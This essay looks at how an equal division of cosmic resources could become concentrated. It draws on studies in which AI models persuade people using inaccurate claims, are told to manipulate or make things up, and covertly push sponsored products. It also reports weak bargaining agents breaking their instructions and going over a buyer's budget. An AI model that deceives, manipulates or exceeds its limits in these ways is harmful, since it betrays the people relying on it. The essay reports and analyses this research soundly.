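In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifts opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagree.

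Almost 30% of the factual claims in the most persuasive conversations were inaccurate, but the inaccuracy does not seem to have made them persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate without becoming significantly more persuasive. Making many claims worked best, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. If buyers' AIs work the same way, they would be nearly as persuasive under a ban on lying.

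*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, debaters who had received extra coaching did as well as it did.

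In the same study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought the other side had lied was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims they heard.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so a shift in opinion is a poor predictor of what people will do. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An AI trying to buy galaxies might likewise have the most success with owners already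 inclined to sell.

Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to divide an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then decide whether to stake a small bonus on their choice. Those who talked to an AI were more likely to switch to the fund it favoured, and to stake the bonus, than those who read one-sided information cards. Telling the AI to use manipulative tactics made no significant difference to either result, although in conversations about public policy the same instruction raised the share of replies containing such tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%. Banning specific manipulative tactics might therefore do little to reduce an AI's influence.

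### What happens when one side has a better agent

Owners may let AI agents bargain for them, which protects them from a persuasive buyer but makes the agent's quality more important. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated agents haggling over real cars, electronics and houses. Sellers with a weak agent received 7–14% less from a buyer with a strong agent than sellers with an equally strong agent did. Buyers with a weak agent paid only 1–2% more. This difference would hurt ordinary owners after an equal division, because they would mostly be sellers. Weak agents also broke their instructions, and one exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases.

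In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their real belongings. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and in two of them some people had a strong model and others a weaker one. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller (about 13% of the average price) and paid $2.45 less as a buyer (about 12%). In one case, the stronger model sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while the weaker one sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

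People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the weaker model's deals 4.06 on average and the stronger model's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants had less reason than real sellers to look closely, because the only deals that went ahead came from a market in which everyone had the stronger model.

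Someone who sold everything and reinvested the proceeds ten times, losing 13% each time, would have only about a quarter of their wealth left, although a single such loss would not turn an equal division into an oligarchy. Repeated losses work like the tilted coin in the yard-sale model, except that the advantage goes to whoever has the better agent.

These experiments show that AI can change opinions and prices without people noticing, but they don't show how many owners would give up a whole share. The participants risked only a pound, a few dollars or a signature on a petition. With a galaxy at stake, most people would take longer to decide and ask others for advice, but buyers would also try much harder, perhaps for years and with far better AI.

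### Equal and loyal advisers

One remedy is to give everyone an equally capable adviser, which would probably have removed most of the price gap in Project Deal. *How to make the future better* recommends making superintelligent advisers widely available, and suggests that an independent agency rate how well AI models help people form accurate beliefs and make good decisions.

But equal access does not guarantee equal results, since large buyers can still buy more of an AI's time than Elena can. The enforcer could reduce this advantage by publishing good forecasts for everyone. In their study of debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that the companies that supply AI could gain power even if all users had the same access, for example by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

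Equally capable advisers may also share the same weakness. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which AI agents shopped for customers. The agents were so inclined to accept the first offer that responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. When one model received 100 search results instead of three, its customers' total benefit fell by 65%. Newer models may have overcome these problems, but if every owner's adviser tended to accept the first offer, the fastest buyers could exploit them all.

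An adviser also needs to act in the owner's interest. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the catalogue at random to promote. The last column of the table shows how accurately people named the promoted books on average, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

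| How people shopped | Chose a promoted book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked promoted books higher | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot that listed promoted books first | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Persuasive chatbot that hid its aim | 41% | 10% |

The researchers used the same AI models in every chatbot condition, so the large differences came from the instructions. This is a good argument for a duty of loyalty that forbids advisers to take instructions or commissions from buyers. Fewer than one in four people noticed any bias even when the chatbot was openly persuasive, so whoever enforces the duty would have to inspect the advisers directly instead of relying on owners to complain.

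Even a loyal adviser could have too much influence. If it can talk Elena out of a sale as easily as the buyer's AI can talk her into one, the adviser is really making the decision. A narrower duty to correct false claims, answer questions and give a forecast would leave more of the choice to her.

### Waiting periods

The enforcer could require Elena to confirm the sale after a delay, because the effects of persuasion fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 36–42% of the change in opinion remained after a month. In the study with debaters, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

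These figures are for people who had only one or a few conversations. If the buyer's AI could keep talking to Elena every week, a delay would do much less, so the enforcer would also have to ban contact during the delay. A delay alone also does not correct a lie she still believes or give her the buyer's forecast.

A waiting period can also discourage honest buyers. Suppose Elena agrees to sell a galaxy for $500 and can cancel at any time in the next year. She will cancel if the market price rises to $1,000 and confirm if it falls to $250, so the buyer gets the galaxy only when it is worth less than the agreed price. Buyers would therefore offer less from the start. The enforcer could avoid this by letting the parties set the price when Elena confirms, but she would then have to wait a year to find out what she will receive.

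*How to make the future better* also favours explicitly temporary commitments where people do not yet know enough to decide well, such as on the use of space resources. Applied to galaxies, this would mean allowing only leases at first, perhaps for 20 years, and permitting permanent sales later.

### Telling the seller what the buyer expects

In the book experiment, warnings and labels did not significantly change how many people chose a promoted book. But a label reveals only that someone wants to make a sale, and Elena already knows that the buyer wants her galaxies. It would be more useful to tell her what the buyer thinks the galaxies will be worth.

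If Elena values money 5% less for each year she has to wait, $25,000 in five years is worth about $19,600 to her today. If she knew and believed the buyer's forecast, she would refuse to sell for $500. Disclosure would prevent many trades that happen only because the two sides disagree about the future. Blume and colleagues call agreement to such trades spurious unanimity. If Elena accepts the forecast and still wants to sell, it is probably because she and the buyer want different things.

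But buyers who have to disclose their forecasts have less reason to make them, so perhaps nobody would find out which galaxies are most valuable. A buyer's AI could also hide the crucial number among hundreds of true but unimportant claims. The enforcer could instead make its own forecast, give it to every seller as a single figure, and require buyers to disclose their forecasts only if they were much higher than the enforcer's. None of these experiments tested this kind of disclosure.

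### Cancelling sales that an informed owner would reject

A stricter rule would cancel any sale that the owner would have refused if fully informed. The book experiment included a small test of this idea. About a third of participants kept their book instead of taking $1. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted and let people choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points among those who had used a persuasive chatbot. Most people stood by their choice. However, they could exchange the book only for $1, not for another book, and the promoted books were no worse on average than the others.

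For a galaxy sale, someone would have to work out what Elena would have decided if she had been fully informed. A superintelligent enforcer might predict this well. But if her answer depends on which facts she hears first, the enforcer could get either answer by choosing the order. The rule should consider only what people could have known when she signed. Otherwise, anyone who sold a galaxy that later rose in price could demand it back, and buyers would pay very little for a title they might lose. Applying the test before a sale becomes final would protect both sides better than cancelling the sale years later.

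### When someone understands the deal and still wants it

Yusuf wants to live one ordinary lifetime by the sea, and he has agreed to sell both his galaxies for $1,000 and buy a rowing boat. He has seen the forecasts, and a loyal adviser has told him that he could get 50 times as much by waiting five years. A year after first agreeing, he still wants to sell. His choice passes every test so far. If the enforcer stopped him because no sensible person would accept such a price, it would be judging his tastes rather than whether he had consented.

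The enforcer might still ask where those tastes came from. If the company buying his galaxies also made the AI he has talked to since childhood, it may have taught him to be content with one short life. Parents, teachers and friends shape people's wishes too, and the enforcer could not reasonably cancel every choice they have influenced. A workable rule would cover only influence from people or companies that stand to gain from the sale.

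Yusuf could also change his mind at 90 and want to live another thousand years. Banning the sale of a tiny part of each share would be enough to protect him.

But if a billion people like Yusuf sell the rest to the same buyer, ownership becomes just as concentrated as if the buyer had cheated them all.

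## Conquest and threats between holdings

Yusuf agreed to give up his galaxies, but if no one enforced ownership, a stronger owner could take them by force or threats. How far this would concentrate ownership depends on how much owners spend on weapons and how easily an attacker can overcome a defender.

### What owners lose by arming

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995) studied rivals who have no government above them and divide their resources between producing things and fighting over them. In the simplest version of his model, two owners can seize anything that either of them produces. Each gets a share of the total output equal to their share of the total fighting effort, so

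income = (own fighting / total fighting) × (total resources − total fighting).

Suppose Ada has 120 units of resources and Ben has 80. If Ben spends 50 on fighting, Ada gets about 49 by spending either 40 or 60, and 50 by spending 50, so her best choice is 50. Ben faces the same formula, so his best reply is also 50. Together they produce 100 units and end up with 50 each. They have spent half of their resources on fighting, and both are worse off than if they had left each other alone, but the gap between them has closed.

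Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008), in *The Paradox of Power*, explain that the poorer side has reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting. Ben, who is poorer, puts 63% of what he has into fighting, compared with Ada's 42%. Laboratory experiments support the prediction that poorer contestants often gain on richer ones.

Ben can match Ada only if he has at least 50 units to spend, a quarter of the total. If he has less, he puts everything into fighting and still ends up behind. When he starts with a smaller fraction f of the total, Ada finishes 1/√f − 1 times as rich as he does. If he starts with a tenth, she goes from nine times as rich as him to about twice as rich. If he starts with a ten-thousandth, she goes from 9,999 times as rich to 99 times.

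The result changes if a small military edge decides the outcome. Hirshleifer calls this decisiveness, and the model represents it by raising each side's fighting effort to a power m before comparing the two. When m is 1, an owner who puts 10% more effort into fighting than a rival gets 52% of the output. When m is 10, the same edge gets the owner 72%.

| Ada and Ben start with | Decisiveness (m) | They spend on fighting | They end with |
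|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 80 | 1 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| 180 and 20 | 1 | 43 and 20 | 94 and 43 |
| 120 and 80 | 10 | 88 and 80 | 23 and 9 |
| 180 and 20 | 10 | 30 and 20 | 147 and 3 |

Conflict concentrates wealth most in the last case, where Ada was already much richer and a small edge is enough to win. Ben loses 85% of what he had, and Ada's share rises from 90% to 98%. An equal division therefore gives people some protection from conquest at first, but they lose it if sales or unequal growth make a few owners much stronger than everyone else.

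Hirshleifer found that rivals can keep dividing their effort between production and fighting only if the returns to fighting diminish sharply and everyone earns enough to survive. Otherwise they fall into disorder or someone takes control. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, reached the opposite conclusion about decisive fighting when each side is a group whose members decide separately how much to contribute. Group members are tempted to leave the fighting to one another, which may be why such conflicts are more stable. An owner with an army of obedient machines does not have this problem, so Hirshleifer's more pessimistic result seems the better guide here.

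All these examples assume that an unarmed owner loses everything to anyone with a single weapon. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer also considered a model in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of their ratio. An unarmed owner can then keep a substantial share, and peace can last without an enforcer. If Ada and Ben had 200 units between them, both would stay unarmed as long as spending 10 units on weapons raised the spender's share by less than about 2.5 percentage points.

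### Why owners might fight when a bargain would cost less

If both sides know how a war would go, they should be able to agree on a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Chang and Luo (2017) describe this as the conventional view in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*. Suppose Ada has a 60% chance of conquering Ben's 100 galaxies, and each of them would lose the equivalent of 10 galaxies by fighting. On average, a war would gain Ada 50 galaxies and leave Ben with 30. If Ben instead hands over between 50 and 70 galaxies, both do better than they could expect to in a war.

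In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon set out three reasons why such bargains can fail. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a motive to exaggerate. If Ada and Ben each believe they have a 70% chance of winning, Ada will demand at least 60 of the 100 galaxies and Ben will insist on keeping at least 60. Ben could prove his strength by revealing his hidden weapons, but that would tell Ada where to aim. Distance makes the problem worse, because an owner in the Andromeda galaxy sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago and cannot tell what anyone there has built since.

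Bargains also fail when someone cannot make a binding promise about the future. If Ben's holding is growing faster than Ada's, he may sincerely promise never to attack her, but nothing will hold him to it once he is stronger, so Ada may prefer to fight while she can still win. Unequal saving could therefore lead to war long before the owner who saves more has bought up much.

Fearon's remaining reason is that some things, such as a holy site, are hard to divide. He thought this mattered less, because one side can usually take the object and compensate the other. For example, there is only one Earth, but many people would give it up for enough galaxies, though someone who considers it sacred might not.

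An enforcer could help with the first two problems by inspecting both sides' weapons and holding them to their promises. But a bargain that prevents a war does not necessarily protect the weaker owner. Ben still loses at least 50 galaxies to Ada under the bargain.

### Whether attack or defence has the advantage in space

Ada could demand much less if she had little chance of winning. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025) that an attacker would usually be in this position in a war between galaxies. He imagines a war between two equally advanced civilisations, one in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda, each using the energy of a whole galaxy. He concludes that the attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender and would probably lose more than it could gain. Millidge says he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong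 about particular points.

The podcaster Rob Wiblin explains the three weapons that Millidge considers. One is a beam of about 10^35 watts, which an attacker could make by combining lasers from across its galaxy. It could blow the Earth apart in about a millisecond, and it would arrive without warning because it travels at the speed of light. But the attacker sees a target 2.5 million light-years away as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to hit after that long, but a habitat that keeps changing course could be almost anywhere.

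The attacker could instead launch projectiles that steer towards their targets. One that travels at 90% of the speed of light arrives about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, which gives an alert defender time to prepare. The defender can deflect it rather than destroy it, since a small push far from the target makes it miss unless it has enough fuel to correct its course. A sideways speed of one metre per second moves it over 30 million kilometres off course in a thousand years, about 2,500 times the width of the Earth.

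An invasion fleet has to slow down when it arrives. If braking takes nine tons of fuel for each ton of ship, the attacker has to launch ten tons for every ton that arrives. The exhaust also points towards the defenders, possibly for thousands of years, and may reveal the fleet. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge adds that braking with magnetic sails would not hide the fleet either, because the drag would make it glow in every direction.

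These arguments apply to defenders who have prepared. Millidge makes exceptions for young civilisations, which an attacker could destroy in a first strike using few resources, and for attackers who want to destroy an enemy however many resources it takes. Preparing also means giving up some efficiency, because the most efficient way to use a star's energy is to surround it with collectors, which are easy targets. Wiblin describes a safer arrangement in which the defender removes hydrogen from its stars and spreads it among billions of moving habitats.

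The case for defence is also much weaker inside the solar system, where most owners would live at first. Light takes only about four hours to get from the sun to Neptune, so an attacker's information would be hours old instead of millions of years old. Many strategists believe that attackers already have the advantage in Earth orbit, but Townsend argues in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* that this is a misperception that encourages arms races. If he is right, owners could waste a great deal on weapons just because they believed that attack was easy.

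If defence does have the advantage, it protects large holdings as well as equal ones. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that owners could then keep their initial star systems indefinitely unless they traded or gave them away. This would protect people who kept their original shares, but if a few owners had bought most of the galaxies, nobody could take those back by force either.

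A defensive advantage also does not protect everyone from a very rich enemy. Suppose it takes the yearly output of 1,000 galaxies to conquer one. An owner of a million galaxies would usually have better uses for that output, but could conquer one galaxy as a warning to other owners. If that frightened 2,000 of them into each handing over a galaxy, the attacker would gain more than it had used in the attack.

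### Threats that need no attack

Some threats do not require the owner to attack anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he agrees, she uses them for things he does not value. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat. In either case, he would think the world better if Alice had never existed, which he would not think in a moral trade.

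Suppose Alice and 100 other people own one galaxy each. With a hundredth of her galaxy, she can create something so horrible that any of the others would give up half of their own galaxy to prevent it. If she threatens each of them separately and they all give in, she ends up with 51 galaxies, slightly more than half of the total, without using any of her own resources. Better defences would not help her victims, because she would carry out the threats inside her own galaxy.

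The others might doubt her threat, since she would gain nothing by carrying it out after it had failed. To convince them, she could build an AI that would carry it out automatically. Her victims could respond by binding themselves never to give in, and if she knew they had done so, she would have no reason to threaten them. But both sides might commit themselves before either learns what the other has done, and the AI would then carry out a threat that nobody wanted carried out.

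Even a few such failures could do immense harm. If a unit of suffering is 100 times as bad as a unit of flourishing is good, spending 1% of all resources on carrying out threats would cancel the value of the other 99%. If every victim gives in, no threats are carried out, but resources still move to people willing to make them. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people with the best moral views might be among the least willing to make threats, and could lose most of what they own.

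They say they have not studied threats in depth, and that little public research exists because writing about the subject may make threats more likely. They also doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. People who expected to profit from threats might refuse to support it, or demand payment for their support.

A ban on extortion would also be hard to apply. If Alice raises animals because she likes meat and Bob pays her to stop, they have made a trade. If she started the farm only so that he would pay her to close it, she has extorted him. The farm and the contract may look identical in both cases, so an enforcer would have to judge whether she would have started the farm if Bob had not been there to pay. It would be simpler to ban the worst things people could threaten to do, whatever their reasons.

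### The nightwatchman proposal

Forethought proposed such an enforcer in August 2026, developing the suggestion in the *AI 2040* supplement. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", named after Nozick's minimal state. It would enforce a narrow code: respect other people's property, do not destroy the universe and do not create astronomical amounts of suffering. Otherwise, the inhabitants of each star system could govern themselves as they wished.

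The enforcer must already be present because news travels too slowly between galaxies for anyone farther away to punish a conqueror in time. Forethought notes that past empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship once took to sail from England to Australia. The owners of neighbouring galaxies might also prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave someone else to punish the conqueror.

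Some dangers could spread even if defence has the advantage in war. Physicists have speculated that empty space might be able to fall into a more stable state. This process, called vacuum decay, would destroy everything in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that the most advanced technology possible would let someone trigger it deliberately. Anyone who could do so could extort other owners without conquering them, and no defence would protect those who refused.

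Each nightwatchman would have to remain stronger than everyone else in its star system combined. It would monitor the growth of local industry and the creation of new superintelligences, and ensure that every new superintelligence was either loyal to it or unable to interfere with it. It would let probes leave only if they carried a copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed rules against wasteful racing. It would probably also need to inspect how people used their computing power, since they could use it to create suffering.

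A nightwatchman could also enforce contracts if the parties asked it to. Forethought imagines a long-distance trade in which Earl on Earth runs hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) while Andy in Andromeda runs copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer that runs hedonium may look the same as one that runs Earl. If Andy cheats from the start, Earl may keep running hedonium for more than two million years before he finds out. A nightwatchman in each galaxy could check that both men kept their promises. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that nightwatchmen could collect taxes and pay for public goods.

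Nightwatchmen would accept updates from legitimate authorities. If everyone voted to add a prohibition, or someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, the nightwatchmen would receive a message and change their behaviour. Forethought leaves open who should vote and how. As the universe expands, the most distant settlements will eventually stop receiving messages, so their nightwatchmen would have to keep following the last update they received.

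The timing matters because nightwatchmen sent later might never catch up with the first probes, or might arrive to find a colony too strong to control. Probes that are slow and cannot copy themselves could safely leave without a nightwatchman. According to *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output would probably be enough to send small, fast probes to every star system in the Milky Way and every other galaxy within reach. People might therefore have very little time to agree on a code once such probes became possible, unless they agreed to delay the launches. Forethought favours a delay, to choose the code carefully and to learn more about the dangers it should cover.

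### Objections to the nightwatchman

Forethought recognises that the proposal would lock in a set of rules. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral progress, while one that was too narrow or too easy to change could let dangerous people find loopholes or rewrite it. Forethought thinks the proposal may be close to the least lock-in that would still prevent catastrophe, and it is less restrictive than letting one AI make all the important decisions in every star system.

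But the people who agree to the code could leave out protections that others need. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a similar enforcer for present-day Earth. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the enforcer would warn it that the invasion would fail and, if necessary, destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. The essay suggests, as a regrettable concession, that China might support the arrangement only if the enforcer made an exception for an invasion of Taiwan. Powerful owners could bargain for similar exceptions before the first probes left, and the enforcer, which nobody could overpower, would then protect what they gained.

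The nightwatchmen could also all share a flaw, which would be dangerous because each could overpower the people around it. Using several designs would make a universal failure less likely but increase the chance that at least one design was flawed. If each design independently has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using one design means a 1% chance that every nightwatchman fails. With ten designs, that chance falls to almost zero, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to nearly 10%. Several designs are better if a failure harms only the galaxies where it happens, but a single design is better if one rogue star system could destroy the universe.

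Protection against that kind of disaster would also have to be extremely reliable. If there are 20 billion galaxies with about 100 billion stars each, and every star has a nightwatchman, each nightwatchman's chance of failure has to be below one in 2 × 10^21 to keep the expected number of failures below one. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software could achieve this.

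The nightwatchmen would also watch people closely, and some would see this as a loss of freedom or privacy even if it brought benefits. Forethought thinks they might have to monitor every large industrial facility, though perhaps not every person. They could watch less closely for minor offences, such as avoiding a tax, than for attempts to destroy the universe. They could also switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. If most people live after that time, only a small fraction of all lives would be lived under surveillance. But nobody would then prevent the owner of an isolated galaxy from filling it with suffering.

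Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. It would not trust any present government with that power, but it expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably keep to a precise set of duties.

Such a proof would be only as reliable as the definition of those duties. Engineers can define fairly precisely what it means for a probe to leave a star system without a nightwatchman. "Astronomical suffering" is much harder to define, because people disagree about which beings can suffer and how much. The guarantee may therefore be easiest to give for the rule against conquest and hardest for the rule that would stop Alice.

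One reader of Forethought's proposal suggested releasing resources in stages before anyone leaves the solar system, with people's resources growing about tenfold at each stage. The reader estimated that people would reach their full shares of the sun's output after about seven more stages. Engineers could also test nightwatchmen in stages, while corrections could still reach them in hours instead of millions of years.

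## Rules that would keep an equal division from becoming an oligarchy

An enforcer that stopped every conquest would protect holdings of any size, including those of someone who had bought out a billion neighbours. It would need other rules to deal with power that became concentrated without conquest.

| Rule | What it stops or slows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No conquest or threats | Force, and threats that the enforcer can tell apart from trades | Fraud, sale, luck and unequal growth |
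| Tests of consent | Fraud, manipulation and ill-informed sales | Well-informed sales, luck and unequal growth |
| Equal and loyal advisers | Bad bargains and some differences in skill | Sales by people who want to sell, luck and differences in patience |
| Unsellable core with a tradable remainder | Loss of the core through sale, debt or fraud | Concentration of the remainder and of machines |
| Levy paid out equally | Luck, and growth gaps smaller than the levy | Larger growth gaps and sudden purchases |
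| Cap on holdings | Every route, once an owner reaches the cap | Large owners acting together |
| Staged release | Early sale of later instalments | Whatever owners do with instalments they already have |
| Tracing of true ownership | Evasion of the other rules | Every route, if the enforcer has no other rules |

Bans on force and fraud are the least controversial of these rules, but they do nothing about luck or unequal growth, which concentrate wealth in the models even though everyone is honest and peaceful.

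The effect of an unsellable core depends on its size. A core of a trillionth of a galaxy would secure an immensely long life but leave almost the whole universe for sale. If the core were half of every share, no buyer could own more than half of the original stock, though they could still lease more or build machines.

Staged release also has limits. With ten equal instalments, someone who bought up the whole first instalment would own a tenth of the stock. But if those holdings grew a hundredfold before the second instalment arrived, that instalment would do little to restore equality.

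### How large a levy has to be

A levy works on luck and unequal growth directly. Let x be an owner's holding divided by the average holding. Suppose that before the levy, the owner's holding grows g a year faster than the average. The enforcer takes a fraction t of every holding each year and pays the proceeds out equally, so everyone receives t times the average holding. Then

yearly change in x = gx − tx + t.

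The owner stops pulling ahead when the levy they pay equals their extra growth plus the payout. This happens at

x = t / (t − g),

as long as t is larger than g. If it isn't, the owner keeps pulling ahead. The table shows what happens to someone who starts with an average holding and has a one-point advantage in growth.

| Yearly levy | Times the average after 100 years | After 1,000 years | In the end |
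|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 22,000 | No limit |
| 0.5% | 2.3 | 300 | No limit |
| 1% | 2 | 11 | No limit |
| 1.1% | 1.95 | 7.3 | 11 |
| 2% | 1.6 | 2 | 2 |
| 4% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

These figures assume that the owner is too small to affect the average, but an owner with no limit would eventually grow large enough to affect it.

A levy just above the growth gap still allows large fortunes, and slightly underestimating the gap could remove the limit. The gap could also change a great deal. Astral Codex Ten points out that if the United States grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America would be about nine times as large as China after ten years. At those rates, a levy would have to take more than a fifth of all holdings every year to keep inequality between owners from growing without limit.

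The enforcer could therefore tie the levy to the average return on investment. Suppose one owner reinvests 90% of their returns and most people reinvest 60%. The owner's wealth would grow 1.5 percentage points a year faster than most people's if returns were 5% a year, and 30 points faster if returns were 100%. A levy equal to 40% of the average return would exceed the gap in both cases.

The payout also has to keep pace with growth. In Astral Codex Ten's scenario, governments peg a citizens' dividend to computing power, and the dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. A payout fixed at $25,000 would then be one sixty-fourth of the pegged one.

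Even a well-chosen levy is slow to undo a sudden purchase. Someone who bought 1,000 shares on the first day, and whose holding then grew no faster than average, would still own 136 times the average after a century of a 2% levy. The owner would have plenty of time to use the power that comes with such a large holding. A waiting period or an unsellable core would address this better than a higher levy.

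### What a levy does to saving

The formula assumes that people add the payout to their holdings. If everyone except the fast-growing owner spends it, the levy reduces everyone's growth by the same amount, and the owner pulls ahead about as fast as before.

The enforcer could prevent this by paying the proceeds as capital that people may not sell or borrow against. One reason Trammell and Ho give for distributing capital instead of cash is that people tend to save too little. That reason would be stronger here, because when one person spends instead of saving, everyone else becomes more exposed to the power of the largest owners.

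A levy can also slow the economy's growth. Suppose investment always returns 5% a year and everyone has a discount rate of 1%. In the simple model of patient saving, people spend 1% of their wealth each year, and their wealth grows by 4%. A 2% levy reduces the return on saving to 3%. Because of this lower return, and because people can count on future payouts, they spend 3% of their wealth each year and it grows by only 2%. After a century the economy is a seventh of the size it would have been, even though the enforcer has returned every dollar it collected. Locking the payouts would reduce this loss, at least once people had spent their unlocked savings.

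The loss depends on what the enforcer charges for. A levy on machines discourages people from building them, but a levy on shares of sunlight doesn't reduce the supply of sunlight. Once growth ends and most income comes from natural resources, a levy could fall mainly on those resources and do much less harm.

Stored fuel is an exception, because an owner who expects to pay a levy on unburned hydrogen has a reason to burn it sooner. With the same discount rate and levy, people would burn 3% of the remaining fuel each year instead of 1%, and after a century they would have 5% left instead of 37%. Charging owners only when they burn fuel would avoid this, but an owner who hoarded fuel would then pay nothing, however powerful the hoard made them.

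### How owners might avoid a levy

Dividing a large holding among friends does not reduce a levy that takes the same percentage from everyone, so owners would mainly try to hide their property or understate its value. Under a 2% levy, an owner with a one-point growth advantage would end up with twice the average. If the owner hid 40% of the holding, they would pay only 1.2% of its true value but still receive a full payout, and would end up with ten times the average. If they hid half, the levy would no longer limit how far above the average they could rise.

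Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen watch less closely for tax evasion. That is reasonable for small owners, but tolerating evasion by the largest ones could defeat the purpose of the levy.

Solar farms are hard to conceal, but the enforcer would have much more trouble valuing a private company with secret designs. In the 1960s, the economist Arnold Harberger proposed letting owners state the value of their property, on condition that they sell it to anyone who offers that price. Owners who understated the value would risk losing the property. But a very rich buyer could use the rule to take property from people who wanted to keep it, so the enforcer might apply it only to the largest holdings.

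### Caps and hidden owners

A cap on wealth limits how much a person can own, no matter how they became rich. If ten billion people lived under a cap of 1,000 times the average holding, resources would have to be divided among at least ten million owners. Under a cap of 1% of the total, 100 people could own everything and might agree to act together.

A generous cap, such as 1,000 times the average holding, would affect hardly anyone at first. An owner whose wealth grew one percentage point a year faster than average would take about 690 years to reach it. Owners at the cap would have little reason to make their holdings more productive, and might waste the surplus instead of letting it go to others. A levy that rose steeply with wealth would leave them some reward for good management.

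A cap on total wealth also misses some of the most dangerous forms of ownership. Someone who owns all the air on a space station may still be poor compared with people who own galaxies. The enforcer would also need to limit how much of a necessity one person may control in one place, or guarantee that residents can leave.

Unlike a flat levy, a cap gives large owners a reason to put property in other people's names. The enforcer would have to look past the registered owner to whoever controls the property, as American law does with Alaska Native stock. That could require reading everyone's contracts. But no more than one person in 100 can own over 100 times the average, so the enforcer could start by inspecting only those people.

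An owner could respond by dividing a fortune among stand-ins who each stay below that threshold. In a population of ten billion, hiding 1% of all wealth this way would take at least a million stand-ins. That many people would struggle to keep the secret, but obedient copies of the owner might be able to keep it.

### Children, digital people and copies

A division among the people alive today leaves open what later people should receive, who may include children, minds that run on computers, and copies of existing people. Giving each of them a full share of any later instalment rewards whoever can create the most people.

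*Splitting the Sun Equally* imagines someone who runs a million copies of themselves, uses the extra shares of sunlight, and then archives all but one copy. An equal share of the sun's output could power far more copies than that, about two million billion if each used as little energy as a human brain. That is more than 200,000 times the number of people alive now, so the first person to make that many copies could claim almost all of the next instalment.

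If everyone made the same number of copies, nobody would gain, because each group of copies would have to support far more minds on the same portion as before. But nobody could safely refuse to copy themselves while others were doing it. Equal yearly payouts from a levy would renew the incentive to make copies each year.

One rule would give each original person a single share, to be divided among all of that person's copies. This would remove the reward for copying but give nothing to children. It would also become harder to justify over time, since a copy who has lived separately for 500 years may have no more in common with the original than a sibling would. If children did receive shares, people could alter a few of a copy's memories and call it a child.

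The enforcer could instead require anyone who creates a person to give that person enough of the creator's own holding for a good life. New people would then add no claims on the common stock, and the rule would treat copies and children alike, so the enforcer would not have to tell them apart. Even a small endowment could be enough. If everyone started with two galaxies and every couple had four children and left them everything, each descendant after ten generations would have about a five-hundredth of a galaxy, which could power a mind like ours for some 10^43 years.

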